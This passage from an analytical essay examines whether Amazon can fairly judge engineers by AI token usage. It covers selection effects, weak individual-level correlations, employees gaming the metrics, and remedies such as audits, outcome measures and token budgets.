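Terkowitz gives no figures for the correlation that the leaders see between input metrics and useful output. Even a strong correlation would not justify judging people by token counts, because better teams may adopt AI sooner.

Suppose AI makes no difference to the output of 100 teams. Fifty strong teams each make 12 releases a week, and fifty weak ones each make 6. If 80 percent of the strong teams adopt AI but only 30 percent of the weak ones do, the adopters average 10.4 releases and the others 7.3. The adopters appear 41 percent more productive, but pushing the other teams to use AI would not increase their releases.

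Amazon's public evidence on its most enthusiastic teams has this weakness. The retail division followed about 50 ordinary teams for most of a year, and Sivasubramanian reports a median 4.5-fold gain in normalized deployment velocity. According to a summary of a talk by an AWS engineer, Liguori (2026), in *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, half of the teams gained less than threefold, and 4.5 was the median of only the stronger half. The summary also reports that the stronger teams had reorganized their work around AI, but the comparison does not show how much each habit contributed. If Amazon chose the stronger half by its results, the 4.5 figure also partly reflects luck.

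Amazon's researchers have tried to get around the problem in other work. For nine months, they recorded the share of each team that used Q Developer, an earlier Amazon coding assistant, and fitted this model:

deployments this week = team's usual level + effect of the week + β × deployments last week + γ × (AI use and other factors) + error

The model controls for some teams always being better than others and for anything that affects all teams in the same week, such as a holiday. Amazon Science reports that the assistant sped up deployments but doesn't give the size of the effect. The model can still give a wrong estimate if a team adopts AI just as it starts an easier project. The result is about the share of a team using a code-completion tool, so it doesn't validate the token count of one engineer running agents.

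A second difficulty is that a correlation across many people leaves a lot of room for error about any one of them. Suppose AI use and useful output both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call strong. A manager who assumed that engineers at the 10th percentile of use had below-average output would be wrong about 23 percent of them.

Amazon's research suggests that individual counts are a poor basis for judgment even when they measure output. In a study of tens of thousands of developers over five years, engineers who got code through review unusually fast tended to drift back to their team's average. The team's pace influenced an individual's pace more than any other factor the researchers examined. They reported velocity by team partly so that nobody would use it to rate individuals.

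Finally, the correlation may not hold once Amazon relies on it. The leaders observed it before engineers read that these metrics could affect their careers. The Bank of England relied on £M3 in much the same way. Amazon could recalculate the correlation every few months and, if it weakens, drop the metric.

### Lower stakes and private figures

Making high numbers less rewarding should reduce gaming but may not eliminate it. The students in the experiment by Charness and colleagues paid for false points that earned them nothing, and KiroRank's official stakes were already low. Some employers see no need to discourage gaming. According to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026), May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told The Wall Street Journal that token rankings can be manipulated and that some of the use is worthless, but that she accepts this.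 One Writer employee used almost 11 billion tokens in March, which cost more than $50,000.

When Amazon restricted its token statistics, it removed the audience for showing off and some of the motive a public score gives people to work harder. It did nothing for employees who were worried about their managers. The restriction also didn't rule out another public ranking like KiroRank, because Mint reports that teams can still decide how to measure their own use of AI.

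### Several measures, outcomes and audits

Using several measures helps if each is hard to fake in a different way. Seven suggests adding the share of newly merged code that engineers rewrite or delete within 30 days. He cites an analysis of 211 million lines in which AI-written code turned over at 1.8 to 2.5 times the rate of human-written code. An engineer who ships many hasty changes would score well on deployments but badly on this measure. Engineers could still game it by waiting more than 30 days to fix bad code.

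Product outcomes can be gamed too, although Seven considers them the only measure that truly resists gaming. At Wells Fargo, new accounts were a product outcome, and staff faked millions of them. Still, the English waiting-time targets did well, partly because patients valued what managers were counting. An outcome measure is most useful when the people who benefit can confirm it, for instance by continuing to use a new feature after launch.

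Random audits require only someone to look at a sample of the work, not a better measure. The evidence for them is indirect. Jacob and Levitt's retests in Chicago show that an investigator can tell cheating from good teaching, and inspectors in England found falsified ambulance times. Neither case shows how much gaming regular audits would have prevented.

In the earlier incentive model, with k = 10 and b = 1, an employee pads usage by 10 units. If an auditor checks a tenth of everyone's usage and only cancels the padding found there, padding falls to 9. If the company instead deducts ten points for every padded point the auditor finds, the deductions cancel out the gain from padding, so employees stop doing it.

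| Remedy | Useful use | Padding | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Halve the reward (b = 0.5) | 1.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Charge the employee 0.5 per unit | 1.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Close the ranking | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Audit a tenth and deduct tenfold | 2 | 0 | 5, minus the cost of auditing |

Audits perform best because they are the only remedy in the table that treats useful and useless work differently, but they need auditors who can tell the two apart. If auditors mistook a fifth of useful work for useless work, useful AI use would fall to 1.8 and the company's gain to 4.5 before costs. Engineers might also stop trying things that could look like waste.

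### Charging for tokens

The charge in the table halves padding but also discourages useful work. The company's gain of 1.25 counts the charge as a transfer from the employee to the company. Closing the ranking produces a larger gain, and no charge can beat it here. Where padding is laborious (k = 0.1), the charge reduces the gain from 4.95 to about 3.7.

Real companies would charge a team or a division, which weakens the effect. If eight people share a budget equally, each bears an eighth of the cost of their own padding, and in the model they still pad by 9.4 units. A shared budget works better if colleagues can see who is using it up.

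Microsoft has gone furthest in this direction. Infobae reports that since July, each of its divisions has had a token budget, employees have been able to see their own spending, and the default model has been a cheaper one. Microsoft has published no figures on whether padding fell. If its bill shrinks, the cheaper model could be the reason, even if employees' requests haven't changed.

Amazon has set no cap on employees' token use. In April its retail division was telling engineers to build first and cut computing costs later, according to Mint. Sivasubramanian's division at AWS has started to track token spending like any other operating cost. He told GeekWire that even the heaviest users there use only a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month, so a manager who pays an engineer's salary may see little reason to ration tokens.
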